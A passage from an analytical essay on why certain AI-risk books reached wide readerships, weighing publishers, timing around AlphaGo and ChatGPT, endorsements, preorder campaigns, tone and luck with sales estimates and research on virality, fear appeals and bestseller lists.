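The match could still have helped the American paperback, which came out in May 2016. Nobody has published the book's sales by year, so the share of the 250,000 copies that sold after the match is unknown. A paperback also attracts new buyers because it is cheaper. BookScan's weekly counts could separate the two effects, because the paperback came out more than six weeks after the last game. If hardcover sales jumped in mid-March, AlphaGo was probably the cause, but the lower price is a better explanation if sales rose only in May.

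*Life 3.0* fits the AlphaGo explanation more easily, since it came out 17 months after the match. But six other books in the sample came out after the match, and none did as well. Wide readership was about as common among the books published before the match (one of six) as among those published after it (one of seven).

Four of the seven later books reached at least a moderate readership, compared with two of the six earlier ones. However, six of the later books came from trade houses, and only one of the earlier ones did (Barrat's). The later books may have done better because the public was more interested in AI, because they had better publishers, or both, and these effects can't be told apart.

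The news may also have influenced publishers. Trade publishers usually sign a book a year or more before it appears, so editors probably agreed to most of the books of 2019 and 2020 after the AlphaGo match. They could have concluded from the match that AI was a subject for general readers, though they could equally have concluded this from the sales of *Superintelligence*. On this account, the match affected who published AI risk books more than how many people bought them.

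Ord's *The Precipice*, which covers natural and engineered plagues as well as AI, came out in the month that the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The timing made the book unusually topical, but many bookstores in Britain and the United States closed that month, public events stopped, and the pandemic dominated the news. Without sales figures, there's no way to know whether the pandemic helped or hurt the book overall.

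### How much newspapers wrote about AI

A list of famous events is a poor measure of public attention because it depends on what people remember. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured coverage directly. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed. Fast and Horvitz also calculated the share of each year's articles that were about AI.

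AI's share of the newspaper's coverage was lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. The researchers weren't sure why it climbed, but they pointed to progress in neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting where computer scientists had discussed the long-term risks of AI. The climb began about four years before Barrat's book and more than six years before AlphaGo.

Coverage of AI grew, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. However, the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. "Doomsday" was among the subject labels most closely tied to AI articles in 2010–2015.

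That tripling rests on few cases, since the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, or about eight a year. A paragraph counted if just one of the three workers saw the fear in it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the labels was wrong. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact multiple, partly because it also appeared on the discussion site Reddit. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labeled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where the fear of losing control rose in much the same way.

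Their data stop within three months of the AlphaGo match, too soon to show whether it had a lasting effect. Google Trends, a free tool that tracks how often people search for a phrase each week, could fill that gap. It sets the busiest week at 100 and scales the others to match, so a rise from 10 to 100 could mean 500 searches in the busiest week or 500,000. The scores could date a surge of interest in *Superintelligence* to August 2014 or March 2016, but they can't show how many copies were sold. No published study seems to have tried this with these books.

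### Was Barrat a year too early?

*Our Final Invention* came out nine months before the British edition of *Superintelligence*. In between, Google bought DeepMind and Hawking's article appeared, so an editor who received Barrat's book in autumn 2013 had less reason to think the subject urgent than one who received Bostrom's the following summer.

The DeepMind purchase, Hawking's article and Musk's tweet all came during the first year Barrat's book was on sale, but by then it was no longer new to reviewers or stores. It may have missed most of the benefit of the publicity by a few months.

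Still, being early is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Newspaper coverage of AI had already been rising for four years when Barrat published, and his book got some national attention. The three books of 2015 had much better timing. They came out in the year of the open letter, when Musk's and Hawking's warnings were still in the papers, but all three seem to have sold modestly, though none had a trade publisher. A book with Barrat's publisher and their timing might have done better than any of the four, but probably not as well as *Superintelligence*.

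### Older books after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, public attention to AI grew far beyond its level in the AlphaGo years. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study of newspaper headlines before and after the launch, which found more coverage of AI and more negative sentiment about it. If timing had been the main obstacle for the less successful books, some of them should have found new readers in 2023.

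Publishers evidently thought older books could still find readers. When Quercus brought *Our Final Invention* to Britain in 2023, it was "racing the book out" with a new preface, according to The Bookseller's *Quercus buys Barrat's book on AI*. In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) presented a new preface to his 2015 book on emerging technologies, which Sentient Publications had recently reissued in paperback.

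Neither publisher seems to have released sales figures, so the reissues are evidence only of what the publishers expected to sell. Reissues also cost little to produce, because the book already exists and a new preface takes an author a few days. A publisher can make money on one that sells a few thousand copies, too few to change Barrat's place in the comparison much.

There is no public count of renewed sales for *Superintelligence* or *Life 3.0* either. The Nile, a bookseller, opens its sales copy for the paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a newer AI risk book, with praise from Max Tegmark, "author of Life 3.0". The publisher apparently expected book buyers to recognize *Life 3.0* nine years after it came out, which is a small sign of its lasting fame.

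Weekly BookScan sales figures for all thirteen books from late 2022 to the end of 2023 could settle the question. If sales of every book rose by a similar proportion, demand for the subject had grown. If sales rose only for the two famous ones, new readers were probably buying the books they had already heard of.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the newer book on The Nile's page, is the clearest success among AI risk books since ChatGPT's release. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the nonprofit that published *Smarter Than Us* in 2014, wrote it to argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Little, Brown published it on September 16, 2025. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025) shows that it entered the weekly *Times* list of October 5 in eighth place, three places higher than *Life 3.0*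 reached.

No official sales figure has appeared for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but other books' sales give a fair idea. *Bestsellers 09 29 2025* (2025), a library's list of popular titles, ranks it 13th in nonfiction. The list appears to follow BookScan, because Publishers Weekly printed the previous week's ranks for nine of the same titles a week later, and all nine match. David McCullough's *History Matters*, ranked ninth, had sold 15,205 copies by the end of its second week, including 5,988 in that week. It therefore sold at most 9,217 in its first week, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which ranked lower, must have sold fewer than that.

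The lower limit is less certain. A self-help book by Joseph Nguyen ranked 15th in both the launch week and the following week, when it sold 6,006 copies. It had averaged about 6,700 a week since January, so it probably sold at least 6,000 in the launch week too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore probably sold roughly 6,000 to 9,200 American print copies in its first five days on sale.

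The next week *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* dropped out of the magazine's top 25, so it sold fewer than 3,694 copies. It probably also left the *Times* hardcover list after a single week. According to LibraryAware, 13th place on the October 12 list went to a book by Kevin Fredericks, for which BookScan recorded 3,767 sales, and 14th to one by Hunter Prosper, with 3,922. The last place went to Jill Lepore's *We the People*, so *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have stayed on the list only by ranking above both books with fewer sales than either. The *Times* does sometimes rank books that way (it put Fredericks above Prosper, who had sold slightly more), so a second week is possible but unlikely.

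*Life 3.0* sold an estimated 2,200 to 4,200 print copies in its first five days in 2017. The newer book's launch was therefore one and a half to four times as large, but public attention to AI had surely grown by much more than that in eight years. *Life 3.0* stayed on the list for two weeks.

### A campaign as well as a moment

Besides its timing, the newer book had the advantage of supporters who campaigned to put it on the bestseller list. Soares announced the book in the post *Eliezer and I wrote a book* and asked readers to preorder it to improve its bestseller ranking and increase the first printing. MacAskill's 2022 campaign sought preorders for the same reasons. According to MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people who preordered could attend two online events with the authors. The newsletter also invited designers to compete to make advertisements for the book.

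One supporter reported from a question-and-answer session that preorders had reached about 5,000 before publication. If most of those were for American print copies, they made up more than half of the launch week's sales. This would also explain the steep fall a week later, since a preorder campaign moves purchases forward into the week when they count most. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that without their help the book "might never have" made the list. That is believable, because with 3,000 fewer preorders it could have ranked several places lower or missed the list entirely.

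MIRI (2025) reported that the cost of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income" from it. MIRI wanted to raise an alarm and had donors to pay for it, whereas an ordinary publisher would count such a loss as a failure. About seven people at MIRI, including the two authors, worked on communications. MIRI collected endorsements from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general, and the authors appeared on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts.

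MIRI was also behind *Smarter Than Us*, which came out in 2014 and reached few readers. By 2025 MIRI had a large trade publisher, a full-length book by its two best-known figures, an experienced network of supporters and a public that used chatbots every day. Any of these changes could have made the difference, and they all applied to the 2025 book at once.

Barrat's second AI risk book is a closer test of timing. St. Martin's Press published *The Intelligence Explosion* on September 2, 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This time Barrat was not early, and he had a major publisher, the same news and nearly the same subject, but no comparable movement collecting preorders. His book does not seem to have reached the *Times* list. It was also not in the *Publishers Weekly* top 25 for the week ending September 27, although by then it had been on sale for almost four weeks and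 might already have passed its peak.

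## Tone, titles and difficulty

Two of the books don't fit the common beliefs that fear sells and that difficult prose puts buyers off. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* was frightening and easy to read but never found a mass readership, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* found one despite being difficult to read. "Tone" is also a loose word that can mean how alarming the message is, how certain the author sounds, how difficult the prose is, or whether readers get something to do or hope for. Bostrom, for example, was alarming without being certain.

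### Five books on four scales

| Book | Alarm | Certainty | Difficulty | Remedy or hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | High | High | Low | Little |
| *Superintelligence* | High | Low | High | Strategies, mostly for researchers |
| *Life 3.0* | Mixed with wonder | Low | Low to moderate | A choice of futures |
| *Human Compatible* | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | A new way to design AI |
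| *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Moderate, with jokes | Low | Low | Some |

Barrat wrote as a journalist who had changed his mind. On his second page, he recalls being "drunk with AI's potential" until doubts crept in and "festered" (quoted in John, 2016, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*). By page 5, according to a review on ProQuest, he was predicting that humanity would "mortally struggle with this problem". Bostrom's most frightening passage compares humans to "small children playing with a bomb", but it comes near the end of a long, mostly calm analysis.

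Tegmark mixed fear with excitement. Publishers Weekly called *Life 3.0* an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer", and Knopf Doubleday kept "exhilarating" but cut "demoralizing" when it quoted the review in its publicity. Macmillan advertised Barrat's book with a quotation that called it "a dark new book". The two publishers apparently disagreed about whether dread would attract buyers.

Barrat wrote with far more certainty than Bostrom. He thought that experts who never questioned AI's safety were "suffering from delusions", while Bostrom warned in his preface that many of his own points were "probably wrong". Bostrom titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", and Chace, who later published *Surviving AI*, wrote in *Book Review* that he was coy about the answer. Tegmark sketched twelve possible futures, from a libertarian utopia to conquest by machines, and asked readers which they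 wanted. Chivers wrote as a half-persuaded outsider. His book is often funny, but it opens with a programmer saying he doesn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age.

Bostrom wrote that he had tried to make his book easy to read, but "I don't think I have quite succeeded". Chace agreed, and complained about unexplained words such as "irenic" (peaceable). In July 2014, before Musk's tweet, the Popular Science Books blog gave the book three stars and said that most of it read "more like a textbook than anything else". Seth Baum, reviewing Barrat's book for *Scientific American*'s guest blog, described its prose as "clear, plain language", though he disclosed that he knew Barrat.

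Russell's *Human Compatible* has the most definite remedy. He proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by watching what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since they might know something it doesn't. Bostrom spent about half of his book on ways to limit an AI's abilities or shape its goals, but few general readers could act on them. Tegmark called for strong controls, which Publishers Weekly thought sat "awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling a superintelligence would be almost impossible. Barrat offered the least comfort and was still pessimistic in 2025. Publishers Weekly quotes his second book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, as promising "some hope in these pages but not much".

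### Titles

Buyers see a book's title before its prose, and publishers often have the final say over the title. Barrat's subtitle was *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. Bostrom's was *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which would suit a management report. Tegmark's, *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, contains no threat.

Seven of the thirteen books name a danger or a problem in the title or subtitle. One of those seven, *Superintelligence*, reached a wide readership, as did one of the other six, *Life 3.0*. An alarming title therefore made no visible difference, although a sample this small could easily hide an effect. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a far more alarming title, later made the weekly list with help from a preorder campaign.

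Chivers's title is harder to classify. It comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither hate nor love you but could use your atoms for something else. Someone browsing who doesn't know the remark could find the title reassuring. Weidenfeld & Nicolson later reissued the book as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, a play on Douglas Adams's comic novel, so the publisher probably thought the first title had not worked well.

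### Readability was not necessary, and alarm was not enough

*Superintelligence* sold well despite being hard to read, so a book doesn't have to be readable to sell. But a plainer version might have sold twice as many copies. *Life 3.0*, which the *Wall Street Journal* called lucid, reached the weekly bestseller list that Bostrom's book apparently missed.

Many buyers of *Superintelligence* may never have finished it, but plenty seem to have coped with its difficulty. Of its roughly 21,100 ratings on Goodreads, about 67 percent are four or five stars and only 8 percent are one or two. These figures probably overstate how much readers liked it, because people who give up after a chapter seldom leave a rating.

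*Our Final Invention* also shows that a book can be alarming and plainly written without reaching a mass readership. BookBrowse reprints supporters' blurbs, one calling it a *Silent Spring* for the new century, after Rachel Carson's bestseller about pesticides, and another calling it a "thrilling detective story". Kirkus Reviews (2013) was more cautious a month before publication, remarking that "warnings of future disasters are a hard sell".

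It is unclear whether an alarming tone hurt Barrat's sales. *Superintelligence* was alarming too, and PopMatters' *There's a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book* suggests that some people enjoyed it for that reason. Barrat also had worse timing and less academic standing, either of which could explain his lower sales. His argument didn't depend on alarm, either. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Barrat, Bostrom and Kurzweil, Berke argued that nobody needs a "doomsday scenario" to see how hard it is to build safe software.

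### Difficulty as a sign of seriousness

Defenders of difficult prose can reply that it helped Bostrom. On this account, his dense, heavily qualified book looked like scholarship, so a business leader could recommend it without seeming to believe in science fiction. Barrat's plainer and more frightening book would have been riskier to praise in public.

Reviewers treated Bostrom's book as serious work. Brundage (2015) titled his review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, and Thorn called the book a "systematic and scholarly study" in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*. Even the sales copy, which the ML Anthology site reproduces, presented the book's "difficult intellectual terrain" as a selling point. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), a critic who thought Bostrom knew too little about machine learning complained that people quoted him "as gospel".

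The endorsements fit the theory badly. Musk recommended Barrat's book on the same weekend as Bostrom's, and he and Obama both recommended *Life 3.0*, which is much easier to read. Prominent people were evidently willing to praise accessible books about AI risk. Difficulty did little to help Yampolskiy's technical *Artificial Superintelligence*, though its specialist publisher may also have limited its readership. *Superintelligence* may have seemed serious because of Bostrom's Oxford post and Oxford publisher rather than its prose.

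The theory that dense prose can help a book succeed is plausible, but so far it is based on one book. An experiment could separate the effect of the prose from that of the author's credentials. Researchers could write the same argument in plain and in dense prose, attribute each version to an Oxford professor for some readers and to a filmmaker for others, and ask everyone whether they would recommend it publicly. If the dense version did better under both names, that would support the theory.

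### Which emotions people pass on

The best-known study of emotion and sharing, *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), tracked 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between August and November 2008. A program checked every 15 minutes which articles were on the paper's most e-mailed list, and about a fifth made it. Human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for how much awe, anger, anxiety or sadness each would evoke. The researchers controlled for each article's length, its author's fame and its time in prominent places on the page.

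An article one standard deviation angrier than average was 34 percent more likely to make the New York Times most-emailed list, so a 20 percent chance would become about 27 percent. The same increase in awe raised the chance by 30 percent and in anxiety by 21 percent, while the same increase in sadness lowered it by 16 percent. Berger and Milkman argue that people share what stirs them up, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Practical usefulness helped as much as awe. Harder prose made no detectable difference, but few newspaper articles are as hard to read as Bostrom.

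The researchers also tested the effect of anger on 45 people. Some read a story headed "United Smashes Guitars", about an airline that refused to pay for the damage, and others read a milder version headed "United Dents Guitars". Willingness to share averaged 5.7 out of 7 for the angrier story and 3.4 for the milder one. Both the headline and the events differed, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the headline.

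If these findings apply to the AI risk books, readers should have talked about both Barrat's dangers and Tegmark's cosmic futures. The gap between awe and anxiety is well within the margin of error, so there is no good reason to expect Tegmark to do much better. The findings also may not carry over to books, because e-mailing a free article is far easier than paying $28 for a book and reading it. Many of the anxious articles of autumn 2008 were about falling stocks and house prices, which threatened readers' savings at the time, while superintelligence was a more distant worry in 2013.

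### When a bad review helps

Repeated complaints that *Superintelligence* was hard to read might have been expected to reduce its sales. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) examined how criticism affects book sales, using BookScan figures for 244 hardcover novels that the *New York Times* reviewed between 2001 and 2003. They scored each opinionated sentence in a review separately and out of context, and counted the review as bad if fewer than half of those sentences were favorable. They then measured how sales changed in the week after the review.

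Good reviews raised sales by 32 to 52 percent. Bad reviews lowered sales by about 15 percent for authors with at least ten earlier books, but raised them by about 45 percent for authors with no more than one, probably because people learn from a bad review that an unknown book exists. In a follow-up experiment with 252 people, a bad review of an unknown book put readers off at first, but after a delay it made no difference whether the review had been good or bad, apparently because readers had forgotten which it was.

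Both estimates for bad reviews are imprecise. The 95 percent range for new authors runs from a 2 percent fall in sales to more than a doubling, and the estimate for established authors depends on only 23 books. The gain is also small in absolute terms, since the median novel in the sample sold 368 copies a week and a 45 percent increase would add about 170.

The study suggests that complaints about Bostrom's prose did little harm while most Americans had never heard of him. But readers of fiction may want different things from readers of philosophy, and calling a book difficult isn't the same as calling it bad. In the *Telegraph*, Chivers found *Superintelligence* hard to read but rewarding, which probably works more like a good review than a bad one.

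### Fear and the promise of a remedy

In psychology, a "fear appeal" is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message moved people toward its advice by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of those who saw the message would score above the average for those who didn't.

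The effect was 0.43 for messages that included assurance that the advice worked or that people could follow it, and 0.21 for messages that included neither. Stronger fear was no more effective than moderate fear, though only 21 samples tested this. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of assurance separately, in 158 comparisons that partly overlap with the earlier ones. The effect was 0.35 for messages that included an explanation that the remedy works and 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people they could carry it out made no clear difference.

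These results seem to favor Russell, who explained how the problem might be solved, even though his readers couldn't solve it themselves. Yet *Human Compatible* apparently reached fewer people than *Superintelligence*, whose remedies were less definite. So a more definite remedy was not the deciding factor, although it may have helped Russell in ways the patchy sales data can't show.

About 80 percent of these messages were about health, where the danger is personal and the advice is usually something like getting a vaccine. For environmental and social topics, which are closer to AI risk, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06. Some health researchers go further. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* argues, for example, that fear appeals change behavior only in rare circumstances, when people feel both threatened and able to act.

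None of this research measured book sales. The nearest evidence is *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, which found that fear generally made people look for more information and talk about the subject. A frightened person might therefore buy a book or mention it to a friend. But shoppers can skip a book if they find its cover too grim, whereas people in experiments have to look at the message they are given.

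### How to rate tone without hindsight

Knowing how a book was received changes how people read it. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, wanted to travel back in time and give everyone a copy of *Superintelligence*, which he thought "clearly sets out" the problems. The blogger who compared it to a textbook in July 2014 didn't know that it would become famous. Readers who know this may mistake Bostrom's hedging for authority and Barrat's bluntness for overreach. The ratings in the table above could have the same bias.

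Individual reviewers also disagree. A newspaper reviewer's headline was *'Superintelligence' an enjoyable read* (2016), and an academic journal praised Bostrom for avoiding jargon, while Chace complained that he used it.

A readability formula removes personal taste from one of the four scales. Berger and Milkman used the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires:

grade = 3.13 + 1.043 × √(words of three or more syllables in 30 sentences).

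Sixty of these long words give a grade of 11.2, about the average for the newspaper articles, and 150 give 15.9. The formula is crude for this subject. "Artificial intelligence" adds two long words every time it appears, while "percept", which Chace also objected to, counts as easy because it has only two syllables.

For the other scales, a fair comparison needs human raters and a fixed procedure:

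1. Take passages of equal length from the same places in every book, such as the first chapter, the middle and the last chapter. Remove names and titles.
2. Define each scale in writing, from 1 to 5. For certainty, 1 might mean that the author qualifies nearly every claim, and 5 that the author treats catastrophe as settled.
3. Find at least three raters for each scale who don't recognize the books and don't know what the study is meant to show. Berger and Milkman used a separate group of three for each emotion.
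4. Check that the raters agree. Berger and Milkman's scored above 0.70 on every scale, where 1 is perfect consistency. If agreement is much lower, rewrite the definition and start again with new raters.
5. Rate the titles and subtitles separately, since many people see only those.
6. Record all the scores before looking up any sales.

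## Weighing the factors together, and the part played by luck

Publisher, platform, endorsements, news and tone each fit only some of the thirteen books, but a combination of them might fit all thirteen. The simplest way to look for one is to mark each book yes or no on every factor and compare the answers with its readership class.

### The five factors in one table

The rules for a "yes" are:

- Large trade publisher: an imprint of a large trade group published the book in Britain or the United States.
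- Strong platform: the author had written or edited a trade book in the previous ten years.
- Endorsement: someone famous outside academia recommended the book within three months of its first publication, and the recommendation made the news.
- AI news: the book came out between January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, and February 2020, before the pandemic dominated the news.
- Measured tone: the author treats catastrophe as a possibility, not as the expected result.

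| Book | Large trade publisher | Strong platform | Endorsement | AI news | Measured tone | Readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| *Life 3.0* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| *Our Final Invention* | Yes | No | No | No | No | Moderate |
| *Human Compatible* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| *The Precipice* | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Moderate |
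| *The Alignment Problem* | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Moderate |
| *Possible Minds* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Small |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Small |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Small |
| *Smarter Than Us* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Small |
| *The Technological Singularity* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Small |
| *Artificial Superintelligence* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Small |
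| *Surviving AI* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Small |

Christian gets a "yes" for platform because of *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), and Brockman because of the essay collections he had edited. The tone column is the least precise, and a stricter rater might well change a few entries.

### What the table seems to show

Both widely read books had a famous endorsement and a measured tone, and came out amid plenty of AI news. *Superintelligence* had neither a large trade publisher nor, by the rule used here, a strong platform, so neither was necessary. All seven little-read books also had a measured tone and came out amid plenty of AI news, so those two factors together were not enough. The endorsement is the only factor that both widely read books had and the other eleven lacked.

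*Superintelligence* also differs from the last four books in the table only in its endorsement, as *Life 3.0* does from *Possible Minds*. Taken at face value, these comparisons mean that a famous endorser twice won a wide readership for a kind of book that otherwise had few readers.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The first column gives Oxford University Press and Chace's private label the same "no". *Possible Minds* is a collection of essays by many writers, which may have mattered more than who praised it. *Human Compatible* and *The AI Does Not Hate You* have identical rows but different readership classes, so either the classes are wrong or something outside the table made a difference. *Architects of Intelligence* did worse than *The Alignment Problem*, and the only difference between their rows is that *Architects of Intelligence* had AI news. It is much more likely that it did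 worse because Ford's publisher specialized in programming manuals than because the news hurt sales.

The result for endorsements also depends on the three-month limit. Musk recommended *Our Final Invention* ten months after publication, so a one-year limit would change Barrat's "no" to a "yes", and endorsement would no longer guarantee a wide readership. The table would fit again if endorsements worked only for measured books published amid AI news, but an explanation is weak if a new condition can be added for every exception.

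Whether Bostrom had a strong platform is just as doubtful. He ran an Oxford institute and had given interviews to the BBC, which many people would count as one. If his entry is "yes", both widely read books had a strong platform behind them, and that single change makes a platform look possibly essential instead of unnecessary.

### Why thirteen books can't separate five factors

Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, but the thirteen books fill only nine of them. Seven of those nine contain a single book, so they cannot show how much sales vary among books with the same advantages.

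Isolating one factor requires two combinations that differ in that factor and match on the other four. There are 80 such pairs (32 × 5 ÷ 2), and the table contains nine of them. Only one of the nine isolates tone, and the books it compares, Barrat's and Ord's, also differ in subject, date and much else. Having five books in each combination would require 160 books, more than were written about AI risk in those years.

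The match between a trait and success could also be a coincidence. If exactly two of thirteen books have some trait, the chance that they are also the two widely read ones is 1 in 78. With Barrat's endorsement included, the chance rises to 3 in 78. But people who try to explain a success consider many traits, including the cover, the subtitle and the author's nationality. Someone who checks 20 unrelated traits, each shared by two books, has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one that matches the two widely read books by accident.

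### *Life 3.0* had every advantage

Tegmark's book has a "yes" in every column, so the five factors are confounded, meaning that they occur together and their effects can't be told apart. Suppose the five together multiplied the book's sales by 32. Each might have doubled them, or one might have caused the whole increase while the other four had no effect. Sales figures for one book aren't enough to tell which happened.

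The advantages also helped to produce one another. Tegmark's platform may have brought him the publisher and the endorsement and generated some of the AI news, or he may have been the kind of author who attracts publishers, billionaires and journalists anyway.

Larger samples help, but they leave a lot unexplained. In the 2019 forecasting study by Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues, the method predicted that Linda Lael Miller's novel *The Marriage Season* would sell 14,000 hardcovers. It sold about 110, even though Miller had sold more than a million books and had a strong imprint. The researchers quote a reader who found the novel boring. The low count could also reflect a problem with the data, since they traced some of their other large misses to old books that BookScan had recorded as new. The method also underestimated Paula Hawkins's thriller *The Girl on the Train*, predicting about 1,500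 sales for a book that sold 1.3 million.

### The Music Lab experiment

Explanations of a book's success usually assume that it would succeed again if history were rerun. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine a skeptic arguing about this with a Harry Potter fan. The fan says that the book was what people wanted, and the skeptic points to the eight publishers who turned it down. Only rerunning history several times could settle the argument.

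Researchers did something close to that with songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

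The team ran this design twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the site listed the most downloaded song first. Visitors to the worlds had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the current favorite in the first experiment and almost a 50 percent chance in the second. For a song of middling rank, the chance was about 7 percent in the first experiment and 5 percent in the second.

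Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. Salganik and his co-authors measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In the second experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 for the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. Success also became harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another.

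Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In the second experiment, one song ranked first in seven of the eight worlds, but in the eighth it lost to a song that had no special success elsewhere.

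The audience mattered too. Salganik and Watts later repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The overall level of inequality hardly changed.

### How early success grows

Music Lab demonstrates cumulative advantage, the process by which early success brings visibility, which brings more success. In a simple model of this process, two equally good books start with one reader each, and every new reader asks a randomly chosen earlier reader what to read and takes the advice. By the time there are 100 readers, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so one book has at least four times as many readers as the other in about 40 percent of cases. If each book starts with ten readers instead,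 a split that lopsided happens only about once in 300 tries, even in the long run. Chance therefore matters most early, when a single review or tweet can be a large part of all the attention a book has had.

This suggests that *Superintelligence* would probably have found some readers in most versions of 2014, because it had a good publisher and favorable reviews before Musk mentioned it. But small events that summer could have determined whether it sold 30,000 copies or 250,000. Similarly, *Human Compatible* might have been the famous book if a celebrity had recommended it in its first week.

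Music Lab made it easy for luck to affect the results in one respect, since its songs were free and took a few minutes to hear, so people risked little by following the crowd. But visitors couldn't discuss the songs with friends or read reviews, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

### What a place on the bestseller list adds

A bestseller list works much like the download counts in Music Lab. Sorensen (2007), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, used weekly BookScan figures for hardcover novels to measure how much the *New York Times* list raises sales. Since books get on the list by selling well, he couldn't just compare listed books with unlisted ones, so he used the newspaper's mistakes. In 2001 and 2002 it left out novels 182 times when their BookScan sales should have earned them a place.

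In the 2006 draft of his paper, Sorensen compared 44 novels that entered the list in the bottom three places with 75 that should have been listed but were not. Sales usually fall from week to week, and they fell 7.6 percent for the listed novels and 22.7 percent for the omitted ones. Being listed therefore raised that week's sales by about 19 percent, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

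He also followed each novel's sales before and after it was listed. The effect came mostly in the first week on the list. Store promotions last as long as a book stays listed, so he thought it more likely that the list raises sales by signaling that a book is good or that other people are reading it. A listing added about 14 percent to an average novel's sales over a year. For first-time authors the gain was about 57 percent, though only eleven of them made the list, and for well-established authors he detected no gain.

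A hardcover that would otherwise sell 20,000 copies in a year would gain about 2,700 from the average effect of making the weekly list and 11,400 from the effect for first-time authors. Tegmark was neither a first-time author nor a famous bestselling novelist, so *Life 3.0* may have gained something in between. Even the larger effect can't account for a tenfold gap between books, and the list can't explain Bostrom's sales at all if his book never made it. If cumulative advantage helped *Superintelligence*, it must have worked mostly through reviews, lectures and recommendations.

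These estimates may not apply to nonfiction, because someone curious about AI risk may want only one book on it, while a romance reader may buy several romances. Sorensen mentions a separate analysis of nonfiction in which bestsellers seemed to take sales from similar titles. He didn't measure the effect on paperbacks or on an author's next book, either of which could be larger than the effect on the hardcover.

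### Does quality win in the end?

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt doubts that luck has such lasting effects. He argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that an early lead for a worse product usually shrinks. Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose product A over product B on their own, but by accident 95 percent of the first buyers chose A. If the next group weighs its own taste and the crowd's equally, 55 percent of them will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's total share drops to 75 percent, so the crowd sways the next group less and A's share keeps falling. A can keep its lead only if the crowd's influence is strong enough that each new group chooses A at least as often as earlier buyers did.

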